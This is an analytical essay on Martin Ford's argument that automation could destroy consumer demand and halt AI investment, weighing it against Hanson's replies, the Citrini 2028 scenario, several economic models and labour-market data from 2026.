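1. Truly intelligent machines, advanced nanotechnology and the other inventions that futurists expect will need trillions of dollars of investment.
2. Investors will provide the money only if they expect a strong market for the results.
3. Automating routine jobs takes much less advanced technology, so it will happen first.
4. It will take away the incomes of a large share of consumers, and frighten those who still have jobs into spending less.
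5. Nobody will change the economic system to replace the lost incomes.

If all five are true, investment dries up and technology slows sharply or stops. In Ford's words, technology "could essentially kill itself off".

Ford expected the stall only if governments left the economic model as it was, and much of his book explains how they could change it. The paradox is therefore a warning about policy, and anyone who uses it as an argument against the singularity must also show that governments will fail to act.

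Ford gave one reason to fear that governments will act too slowly. Bill Clinton promised health care reform in 1993, and Congress was still debating it sixteen years later, by which time the internet had become part of daily life. But governments can move faster in an emergency. In spring 2020, the American government began sending most adults up to $1,200 within weeks of passing a pandemic relief law. Those payments were temporary and funded by borrowing, whereas Ford's plan would need permanent taxes.

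He also acknowledged that Karl Marx had made a very similar prediction, that machines would cause mass unemployment, consumers would run out of money, and capitalism would break down. Economies have since had many slumps but not the final collapse Marx expected, partly because new jobs replaced old ones and partly because governments built welfare states. The paradox requires both remedies to fail.

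### An income without a job

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the wage it saves goes partly to its owners as profit and partly to its customers as lower prices. Ford proposed that governments recover the owners' gains through higher taxes on business, capital gains and large incomes, and the customers' gains through a consumption tax.

| Cost per unit | Today | Automated, no new tax | Automated, with new tax |
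|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of ordinary staff | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| Existing taxes | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Tax to recover lost wages | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Other costs | $45 | $35 | $35 |
| Total | $100 | $60 | $90 |

The new tax recovers the $30 that workers lost. The firm keeps the $10 it saves on other costs, so it still has a reason to improve its technology. But it gains nothing from replacing workers, because every dollar it saves on wages goes to the tax. Ford suggested charging firms somewhat less and using the consumption tax to make up the difference. Even so, the tax would reduce what firms are willing to pay for labour-saving AI. This would slow the flow of money to AI companies, though probably far less than a collapse in demand would.

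Ford found it harder to decide how to hand out the money. He planned for an extreme case in which 75 per cent of people have no work, and he thought equal payments for doing nothing would leave them without purpose or hope of advancement. He therefore proposed "virtual jobs", in which people would earn more if they studied, did community work, reported on local government or made choices that helped the environment. An independent board would set the rates of pay, much as the Federal Reserve sets interest rates.

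He expected business owners to resist at first and then see that they had no better choice. Each firm would dislike paying the tax, but the taxes other firms paid would give its customers money to spend, as other firms' wages do today.

### The exchange with Hanson

Robin Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy with very capable machines. In his model, machines at first make workers more productive, so wages rise. Later they can replace workers in most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computers. The economy as a whole could grow at least ten times faster than before.

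Ford called this conclusion "quite counterintuitive" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a blog post about the paper. He argued that growth could not speed up while most people's wages collapsed, because wages pay for most consumption. Income from shares would not replace the lost wages, since a share is worth only what investors expect the company to earn, and companies whose customers have no money will earn little.

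Hanson replied on his blog that this was nothing like standard economics. He argued that extreme inequality might be wrong and might threaten political stability, but would not make the economy collapse. Producers could make what the rich want, and innovation would be just as possible for elite products as for mass-market ones. He added that if labour and capital are the only inputs that earn income, any share that labour loses must go to capital.

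Ford answered with a scenario based on a remark in Hanson's paper that machines could go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent within four years. In it, businesses automate quickly after a widely publicized breakthrough, and unemployment passes 15 per cent. Consumers spend less, so firms lay off more people and automate more jobs, or fail. At 20 per cent unemployment, homeowners who expect to lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages and hoard the cash, reasoning that lenders cannot evict everyone. Renters do the same. Consumption and investment fall, reducing output.

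Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that disruption had to reduce production. Ford pointed to the recession at the time, in which production had fallen.

They disagree more about the size of the economy than about who gets what share of it. Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If the workers' share drops to 20 per cent and output does not change, the owners receive 80, as Hanson expected. If output also shrinks, the owners still gain as long as it stays above 50. The Great Depression cut American output by a little more than a quarter, so by this arithmetic owners as a group could be richer even after a very deep slump. But this assumes that they keep their larger share during the slump, and profits usually fall faster than output when sales drop.

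Ford's doubts about elite markets have some merit. He wrote that nobody can sell forty mobile phones to one person, however wealthy. A $10 billion development cost adds $20 to the price of each phone if 500 million are sold, but $1 million if only 10,000 are sold. Few people would pay that for a phone. But the inventions in Ford's paradox include treatments that greatly extend life, and many rich people would gladly pay $1 million for one. Losing the mass market would therefore hurt some technologies much more than others.

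He also considered the objection that the slave states of the American South survived for generations although much of their workforce earned no wages. He answered that the South lived mainly by exporting, which the world as a whole cannot do. This is correct, but it means the paradox holds only if the collapse reaches most rich countries at about the same time, because a single country that lost its own mass market could still sell abroad.

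In a forum comment, Ford argued that machines cannot replace human buyers, most generally because people ultimately consume everything an economy produces. The steel that General Motors buys, for example, adds to measured output only when someone buys the car. He added that businesses invest only because they expect people to buy something later, and that even government services are for people. Another commenter objected that the owners of machines would have to buy fuel and materials for them, and that this spending also keeps an economy going.

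Ford is right about the steel and the fuel, which statisticians count only as part of the finished product. But new machines, such as those in a data centre, count as investment, and so add to output in the year a company buys them, even if no consumer ever uses what they produce. Ford's principle is about why people invest, not how many people must consume. Formal models are needed to examine whether investment could keep growing for long while most households became poorer.

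The two men also disagreed about speed. Econlib (2011) quotes a later discussion that included Ford, in which a speaker called Robin, presumably Hanson, said that machines had been taking over jobs slowly and methodically and that no flood was about to begin. The post's author replied that the lower part of a long S-shaped curve can look like a straight line for quite a while before it bends. *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), Hanson's review of Ford's next book, still carried the subheading "Seeing dark omens of catastrophe in new tech demos." Speed matters because Ford's mortgage crisis requires a fast change, while a slow one gives workers time to retire or retrain and governments time to adjust taxes.

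### Which jobs go first?

Ford placed the automation of routine jobs at "a much lower point on the technology curve" than truly intelligent machines. He assured Hanson that theoretical physicists would still have jobs. His view assumes that automation proceeds in order from tasks people find easy to tasks they find hard.

AI has not followed that line. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Coding agents now write much of the software at the companies that build them. People still clean hotel rooms, stack shelves and help the elderly dress. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed by the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

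Ford partly foresaw this, writing elsewhere in the book that office workers might be the first targets because replacing low-skilled manual workers often requires expensive, mechanically complex machines. But he did not revise the paradox, which still assumes that routine work will be automated before intelligent machines arrive.

The economic breakdown argument depends on whether machines take over AI research before or after most people lose their wages. AI research could well come first, because it happens almost entirely on computers, some of its results are easy to measure, and the companies that make the tools can use them as soon as they work. Most other employers need years to reorganize around new tools, as factories did with electric motors.

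Automating AI research would also remove very few customers. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 20,000 researchers and engineers. Replacing all of them would eliminate about one in 8,000 American jobs, too few to affect consumer spending. The intelligence explosion that Good described could begin while nearly everyone else was still earning and spending, so the fall in consumer demand that Ford predicts would come too late to prevent it.

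However, a model that matches experts on tests cannot necessarily do their jobs, as the Princeton-led experiment and OpenAI's own figures showed. A model could handle customer complaints and insurance claims long before it can decide which experiment deserves a month of computing time. If models needed another twenty years to develop research judgment, and offices cut staff throughout that time, events would follow Ford's order after all, with office workers losing their incomes first.

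The two kinds of automation could also happen at about the same time. A slump would then prevent a singularity only if it cut off AI companies' funding before their models could continue the research without it. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be hard to stop this way, because it could run on chips the companies had already bought, but one that needed new chip factories would be much more vulnerable.

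### Who would pay for the machines?

Many of an AI company's customers are businesses that want to cut costs, and a slump can make them keener to do so. Ford himself predicted, in a list of warning signs, that weak consumer spending might push venture capital towards robotics and AI because they bring immediate savings.

His own cost figures show how strong the incentive could be. If a firm's product costs $100 to make and sells for $110, the firm earns $10 on each unit before automation and, without the new tax, $50 afterwards. If it then lost half its customers and its costs fell in proportion, it would still earn 2.5 times as much as before. The firm's own layoffs have hardly any effect on its sales, because its workers spend most of their wages elsewhere. A downturn could therefore *increase* spending on AI for a time. The increase could not last, because a firm can save each wage only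 once, and competitors that automate too will force prices down.

An economic slump does not necessarily stop research. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, yet the number of scientists and engineers in the country's industrial laboratories rose from about 11,000 that year to about 28,000 in 1940. Their employers presumably expected customers to return. Investors might behave differently if they thought most people had lost their incomes permanently, and no past slump can test that.

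Governments can pay for technology that has no consumer market. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, and the Apollo programme about $25 billion by the early 1970s. In the last years of the Second World War, the United States spent more than a third of its output on the military. A government that shared Vinge's view of the military advantages of superhuman AI would have a reason to pay for it even in a depression.

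Ford would reply, correctly, that people consume defence too, but a government can decide to buy defence even when households have no spare cash. The tax base is a more serious problem, because in his scenario tax revenue plunges along with incomes just when the unemployed need support. A government could borrow or tax the owners of the machines, but if it could raise trillions that way, it could probably afford Ford's income scheme as well. The paradox would then fail for two reasons, because the state could support both the consumers and the research.

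Very rich people might also fund AI without expecting ordinary sales. Someone who believed superhuman AI could cure ageing, or give its owner enormous power, would not need to sell it. But most large fortunes consist of shares, so Ford's point about share prices applies to them. A $200 billion fortune that lost 80 per cent of its value would still be enough for a large laboratory, but far short of the trillions in his first premise. Private patrons could sustain research through a collapse, but probably only governments could expand it as fast as a hardware-driven explosion would need.

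### Citrini's crisis of 2028

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* brought a similar argument to Wall Street in February 2026. Written by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the analyst Alap Shah, it is a fictional memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents replace office workers, who then spend less. Their former employers come under pressure and invest the savings in more AI, which replaces more workers. The memo calls this a loop "with no natural brake". American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its peak.

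NDTV's *Booming Profits, Rising Joblessness* summarizes how the trouble spreads. Software firms that lose business to AI cannot repay their loans, and well-paid professionals who lose their jobs strain the $13 trillion mortgage market. National accounts still show growth, but the income goes to the owners of capital and never reaches households, which Citrini calls "Ghost GDP". Governments struggle to respond because they rely on taxing wages. This last step is close to Ford's condition that the economic system fails to adapt.

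The day after Citrini published the memo, the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 per cent and the S&P 500 about 1 per cent, according to Kanchwala's *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The memo was not the only cause. IBM fell about 13 per cent that day, according to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), but Anthropic had just announced that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language important to IBM's business. The market's reaction shows that investors were nervous, but it is poor evidence that the memo's scenario is likely.

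Most economists who replied thought Citrini's scenario was incomplete. Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, wrote that it "freezes the economy at step one". Companies cut jobs and workers spend less, but the scenario leaves out what happens when the services those workers provided become much cheaper. Customers would have money left over for other things, and some would buy more of the cheaper services. Albrecht accepts that downward spirals happen, but says that economies normally dampen shocks, so anyone who predicts a spiral must explain why the dampening fails.

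The economist Guy Berger argued that when a company stops paying a wage, the money has to become higher profits, lower prices, new investment or tax revenue, each of which can lead to spending. Brad DeLong called the attempt to turn such good news into a crash "a conjuring trick, not an argument", in a quotation that opens a post by the journalist Josh Barro.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied at greater length, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Its analyst Frank Flight argued that higher productivity normally raises real incomes, and that the scenario works only if the owners of capital never spend what they gain. He added that rising computing prices might slow automation. If companies moved millions of jobs to AI at once, they would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some of the work.

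These replies refute the claim that nothing would slow the spiral, but they do not show that it would slow in time. Owners usually spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, so total spending could fall even if owners spend some of what they gain. Prices may also take years to fall, while mortgage payments are due every month. Limits on computing power would slow the spiral less as companies built more chips.

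Noah Smith took a middle position in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He noted that Citrini had no explicit model of the economy, so readers cannot tell exactly why the economy crashes in its scenario. He could think of two vaguely plausible ways for AI to cause a crash, but he thought neither was very likely and that governments would know how to respond if a crash happened. By contrast, Landymore (2026) reports in *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated* that in October 2026 the credit rating firm Egan-Jones called it all but certain that AI would completely disrupt the economy and wipe out white-collar jobs. That is a bolder claim than Citrini made, since Citrini presented its scenario as a thought exercise.

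Ford expected the loss of consumers to cut off investment in technology, whereas Citrini expected it to make companies spend even more on AI. If Citrini is right, the machines continue to improve while households and banks suffer, so a singularity remains possible.

The crisis would block that route only if it cut off the AI companies' own funding. This could happen through the financial markets, since a 38 per cent fall would make it much harder for companies to sell shares and borrow. But a recession of that size would probably delay AI progress rather than stop it permanently. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009, the year Ford published his book, and deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came three years later.

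## Can output rise while demand and investment collapse?

Suppose automation moves 30 units of income from workers, who spend 95 per cent of it, to owners, who spend 40 per cent. Workers cut their consumption by 28.5 units and owners raise theirs by 12, so total consumption falls by 16.5. Output can stay the same only if investment, exports or public spending rises by the same amount. Martin Ford thought nothing would make up such a shortfall, while Robin Hanson saw no reason for production to shrink.

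The table applies the example to an economy with an output of 100, of which workers receive 60 at first. It leaves out taxes. The last column assumes that investment, exports and public spending stay at 27 whatever happens to incomes.

| | Before automation | After, gap filled | After, gap unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 60 | 30 | 19 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 70 | 43 |
| Consumption | 73 | 56.5 | 35 |
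| Investment, net exports and public spending | 27 | 43.5 | 27 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 62 |

Output falls by 38 units in the last column, far more than the original 16.5, because each lost sale also reduces someone's income. Workers lose about two-thirds of their earnings, while owners as a group end up slightly richer.

Output is by definition the sum of consumption, investment, public spending and net exports, so it cannot rise while all of them fall. But it can rise while workers' spending collapses, if other spending grows by more than theirs falls.

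### What happens to the extra saving

Workers would have saved 1.5 of the 30 units, while owners save 18, so saving rises by 16.5 units, exactly as much as consumption falls. In standard theory, this money returns as investment. When more people want to lend, interest rates fall, and unprofitable projects become profitable. A factory that costs $100 million and earns $4 million a year loses money if the firm borrows at 5 per cent, but makes money at 3 per cent. Lower rates also tend to weaken a country's currency, which helps its exporters, though not all countries can increase their net exports at once. Central banks speed up the adjustment by cutting their own rates when sales are weak.

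Prices can also fall if automation lowers costs and competition forces firms to charge less, so that each remaining dollar of wages buys more. This confidence in markets rests on Say's law, the idea that supply creates its own demand. The economist Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, illustrates it with a shoemaker and a pizza maker, who can each trade their own product for the other's. But if neither is sure that the other will buy, both may stop making shoes and pizza and pick wild berries instead.

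These adjustments take time and sometimes fail. A central bank cannot push interest rates far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. The Federal Reserve reached that limit in December 2008 and stayed there for seven years. A firm with idle machines may not want to buy more at any interest rate. Falling prices can make matters worse, because debts do not shrink with them. If a household's monthly income falls from $5,000 to $3,000, a $1,500 mortgage payment rises from 30 per cent of its income to half. If prices fall by 3 per cent a year, a loan at zero interest still costs 3 per cent in real terms.

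In an ordinary recession, the economy needs low interest rates or extra public spending for a few years. It may need them indefinitely if automation permanently shifts income to owners of capital.

However, machines that can replace a large share of the workforce should also be a good investment, which makes it easier to put the extra saving to use. The gap between saving and investment is therefore most dangerous when machines are just cheap enough to replace people but not productive enough to justify much new investment. Ford described a similar situation, in which routine jobs are automated long before truly intelligent machines arrive.

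### When the workers are the savers

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, says that smart machines can "undermine their customer base". This sounds like Ford's argument, but the mechanism is almost the opposite of the one in the worked example.

The model has two generations alive at once. The young work as programmers or as priests, whose work no machine can do, and save part of their wages. The old spend all their savings before they die. Firms make goods from code and physical capital, and the capital comes from the savings of the young.

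Then an invention makes code last longer. Programmers can charge more for it, so some priests learn to program. The remaining priests face less competition, and wages rise in both jobs. The young save more, capital accumulates and output grows. But the old code remains in use, and new programmers eventually have to compete with it. Their wages fall, the young save less, and the next generation has less capital.

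Better technology could leave an economy poorer if it lowers wages and so reduces saving and capital. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and capital. Doubling the stock of code raises output by 41 per cent if capital stays the same. But if lower saving also reduces capital by 60 per cent, output ends up 11 per cent below where it started.

Kotlikoff expects permanently lower output in such cases, and total collapse only in extreme versions. He reports that one journal after another has rejected the paper as too conjectural.

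In the worked example, owners save a lot, and the danger is that nobody invests their savings. In *Robots Are Us*, owners are old people who save nothing, so a shift of income towards them leaves the economy short of capital. Sachs and colleagues use a related model to explain that a change in labour's share of income would have little effect if the economy had a single consumer who lived for ever. The change matters when workers and owners spend different shares of their income, and the kind of harm it does depends on which group saves more.

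Rich people generally save a larger share of their income than others, and many die with large fortunes, so the worked example seems closer to the truth. Kotlikoff answers that there is hardly any evidence that older generations in rich countries care about the next one. He adds that owners with more than they can spend may move their capital abroad and leave it to their heirs. But capital moved abroad still exists, so this would not reduce the world's total.

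Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of their model, small improvements in the robots leave people worse off in the long run, while large ones leave them better off. This again suggests that mediocre machines are a greater economic danger than very good ones.

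The mechanism in *Robots Are Us* is too slow to prevent a singularity. Each period in the model covers about half of an adult life, so the bust comes decades after the boom, and spending on code is heavy during the boom. An intelligence explosion that lasted a few years would end before a generation reached old age with too little capital.

### Why firms would keep cutting jobs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition keeps firms laying off workers even if every firm can see that layoffs are destroying its market. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but most of the spending those workers cut would have gone to its rivals.

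The paper's illustrative parameters can be put in dollars. A worker costs $100 for a given task, and AI does it for $30, so the firm saves $70. Other sources replace 30 per cent of the worker's lost income, which leaves a loss of $70. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With seven equal firms, the one that laid off the worker bears only $5 of this loss.

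Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Let the extra cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rise steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. The share of tasks that firms automate is then

each firm acting alone: (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k* = (70 − 5) ÷ 100 = 65%

all firms acting together: (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k* = (70 − 35) ÷ 100 = 35%

where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the industry's lost sales per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* the extra cost of the hardest task. A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so understanding the problem does not help it. An agreement to hold back would not last either, since each firm could gain by breaking it. The gap between the two percentages grows with the number of firms and disappears if there is only one.

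The firms in this example still earn about $1.60 more per task than if none had automated, but they would have gained about $6.10 by stopping at 35 per cent. The outcome could be much worse if AI were more expensive. If all tasks were equally easy to automate, every firm would replace its whole workforce, and at any AI cost between $65 and $95 per task, all seven would make lower profits than before. Below $65, the savings would exceed the lost sales.

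Cheaper AI therefore reduces the risk that everyone loses, but AI that produces more per task intensifies the race to automate. Each firm tries to win customers by producing more than its rivals. When all firms do this, market shares stay the same, and the firms have automated even further beyond the level that would maximize their joint profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that customers may still benefit because prices fall.

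The model does not show that *output* would collapse, because in its basic version each firm always produces the same quantity and the price falls until customers buy all of it. The model has one industry, one period and no interest rate, so any money owners do not spend in the industry is lost to it, and nobody can borrow to build something new. In the dollar example, the problem would disappear if owners spent at least half of the savings from automation on the industry's products.

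Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single industry understates the harm, because laid-off workers would also spend less in other industries. That is true, but a model with more industries would also include those that gain from automation, such as chipmakers and data-centre builders. It is unclear whether the total harm would be larger or smaller.

These firms buy more AI than is good for them, even when they can foresee the damage, so the result suggests the opposite of Ford's conclusion about a singularity.

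### Growth without rising wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task people can. In the model, work consists of small tasks of varying complexity, and machines take over more complex ones as computing power grows. New capital pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, while automation pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks.

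Wages can collapse before machines can do every task. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, but soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent. By the time machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn in the same task.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

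| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 per cent a year under business as usual. In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, doubling about every four years, even though wages have collapsed. Machines in this scenario can do all the work of making more machines, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

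Under the simulation's parameters, investment fills the gap in demand that Ford worried about. In the long run, the household in the model consumes only 44 per cent of output and invests the other 56 per cent in more capital. It has a strong reason to invest, because full automation raises the yearly return on capital, after wear and tear, from 4 per cent to 40 per cent.

The model gets this result partly by assumption. A single household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it can make up any lost wages with returns on its machines. Everything it saves is invested. Demand therefore cannot fall short, so the model cannot test Ford's mortgage crisis or any other slump. It does show that low wages are compatible with fast growth. Owners with the same preferences as this household would by themselves save enough to produce the same long-run growth, even if everyone else lived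 on stagnant wages.

Korinek and Suh then let machines do research as well as production. Once machines do enough of both, growth accelerates until modelled output becomes infinite at a finite date. Wages also rise without limit, as in William Nordhaus's model, although labour's share of income shrinks. In another version, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, so growth slows to a halt and wages stay low. Korinek and Suh expect both rapid research and scarce materials to matter in reality, but do not combine them in one model. A lack of customers does not stop growth in either version.

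### Companies that sell only to each other

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an extreme case of growth without consumers. He imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, one by one, because each replacement is profitable. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and its batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If the same happened everywhere, the economy could build mines, roads and factories forever without serving any human purpose.

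In his simplest case, one company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses those robots to produce steel. Neither needs any other customers. If each robot produced enough steel in its working life to build 1.2 new robots, the number of robots would grow by a fifth every generation, so physical growth does not need human consumers.

Starting such a loop is harder. Alexander points out that the earliest companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that did. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would have little reason to, so Alexander thinks one would form only by accident. He also expects people to remain the ultimate shareholders. One of his readers, Graeme, adds that even if most people lost their economic role, a few million extremely wealthy ones would remain as consumers. Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligence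 will emerge in a laboratory before anyone can build an economy around it.

His doubts partly support Ford, who argued that businesses invest because they expect people to buy something eventually. But investors' expectations about customers can be wrong for years. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Many went bankrupt, but the cables stayed in the ground and later companies used them. Investors in AI could likewise fund a great deal of computing power before discovering that too few people could afford the results.

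### Lower wages, lower output and less investment in AI

Ford treats falling wages, falling output and falling investment in AI as stages of a single collapse. Of the three, only a fall in AI investment would prevent a singularity, and falling wages and output would not necessarily cause one.

Wages can fall even while investment in AI surges. Korinek and Suh consider a breakthrough that suddenly makes it possible to automate many tasks. Chips are scarce at first, so computing power earns a very high return and all new investment goes into it. Wages fall early in this surge, as each additional chip replaces more workers.

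AI investment does not have to fall when output falls. If AI companies spend 2 per cent of an economy's output and that output shrinks by a fifth, they need 2.5 per cent of the smaller total to keep spending the same amount. Whether they can raise that much depends on their expected profits and the cost of borrowing. Extra saving by owners lowers interest rates on safe loans, but lenders charge risky borrowers more in a slump. A company that pays for its chips out of its own profits would be safer than one that depends on new loans.

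AI investment could also collapse while wages and output were doing well, for instance if models stopped improving. That would block a singularity, but it would have nothing to do with mass unemployment.

Governments would need different policies for each outcome. To protect wages, they could slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would not need to intervene until about year 14. Slowing automation then would keep wages growing instead of collapsing, but output would eventually be only a small fraction of what full automation could have provided. Societies might also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek argues that the scenarios differ so much that policy must be able to adapt.

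To protect output, a government has to replace the missing spending. In the worked example, owners save 18 units more than before, so the government could borrow 16.5 of those and spend them on public services. If it taxed owners instead, it would have to collect and spend 27.5 units, because owners would have spent 11 of those themselves. It could also give money to workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income does nothing to stop excessive automation in their model, because it doesn't change how much each firm saves by laying off a worker. But it does raise sales, which is what matters for preventing a slump.

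The same policies could do harm in the economy of *Robots Are Us*, where people save too little. Government borrowing would use up savings that could have become capital. Benzell and colleagues recommend redistribution aimed at particular skills and generations, and warn that a blunt measure, such as requiring technology to be open source, can make matters worse.

AI investment is most sensitive to a tax on automation itself. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only this tax removes the whole distortion, while retraining and giving workers shares in their firms only reduce it. In the dollar example, the right tax is $30 per automated task, which equals the sales that the other six firms lose from each layoff. Firms would still keep $40 of the $70 they save, whereas the tax in Ford's example took everything they saved on wages. They would automate 35 per cent of tasks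 instead of 65, so AI companies would lose almost half of their business with these firms. A country that acted alone might also drive automation abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges.

The tax would therefore deliberately reduce the money available for AI, much as Ford expected a collapse in demand to do unintentionally. Transfers to workers would have the opposite effect, because they would keep consumers spending and give firms a reason to buy more AI. A government that used transfers to prevent the breakdown Ford described would also help pay for the next generation of AI.

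## Do jobs, spending and AI investment show a breakdown under way?

In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, Martin Ford listed warning signs of an economic breakdown to watch for over the following 10 to 20 years, a period that ends in 2029. By December 2026 several had appeared, but the two that matter most to his argument had not. American consumers were still spending, and few people had been out of work for long.

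| Ford's sign | Situation in late 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak consumer spending | Spending is strong | No |
| Investment moves into labour-saving technology | Record spending on AI | Yes |
| New industries create few jobs | AI companies employ few people | Yes |
| Poor prospects for graduates | Fewer young people work in jobs exposed to AI | Partly |
| Older, well-paid office workers lose their jobs | Their employment has grown | No |
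| Long-term unemployment spreads to nearly every group | It is low | No |
| Unstable financial markets | Sharp falls in technology shares | Yes |

His list also includes unrest in China, competition for government jobs and bitter political battles. These have so many possible causes that they would be poor evidence for or against him.

Two of the signs that have appeared fit his story less well than the table suggests. Investors are putting record sums into AI while consumers spend freely, but he expected them to do so because consumer spending was weak. In late 2026 investors worry about whether AI companies can earn back what they have spent, whereas he expected markets to become unstable because of doubts about whether consumers would keep their incomes.

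Ford's claim that new industries would employ few people has held up better. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and had taken in more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But the AI investment boom has also boosted employment in factories and construction, which together added 21,000 jobs in November, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Ford dismissed a similar boost from solar panels and wind turbines as one-time infrastructure work, and that may be true of data centres too. Even if the AI industry employs few people, consumer spending can hold up as long as other industries employ the rest.

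Ford also guessed in 2009 that automation was about to make sustained growth difficult. The American economy then grew for more than ten years without a recession, until the pandemic. He was wrong about the timing, but this does not rule out the mechanism.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Ford predicted that automation would hit entry-level jobs hardest and leave recent graduates with low wages or no work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found something similar in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

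Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier.

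Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs rose by about 10 per cent. Ford had called older professionals and middle managers "plump targets" for automation, and thought that young workers with AI tools might take over their jobs. So far AI seems to be better for experienced workers than for young ones. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do the work for them.

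Critics have proposed other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates (reported in Fortune, 2026). Remote work could also matter, because many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, and firms may hesitate to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, in firms they could follow since 2018.

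| What the comparison adjusts for | Shortfall in job growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the shortfall, remote work explains about 15 per cent of it, and education explains about half. After all three adjustments, the data are consistent with anything from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage for exposed jobs, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

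The education result may mean that demand for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree, which favours the second explanation. But exposed and unexposed jobs had already followed different paths during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. According to a review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain began in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large a part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

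Even if AI caused the whole gap, the loss of jobs would be small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the workers in the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in exposed jobs. A 19 per cent shortfall among those exposed young workers amounts to about 1 per cent of jobs in the sample. The share of wages lost would be smaller still, because young workers earn less than average.

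The gap also comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. This is hard on graduates, but it is unlikely to cause the mortgage crisis Ford describes, because most people in their early twenties have no mortgage.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. By then, nearly half of American workers had begun to use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. AI use has therefore become common without yet leading to widespread job losses.

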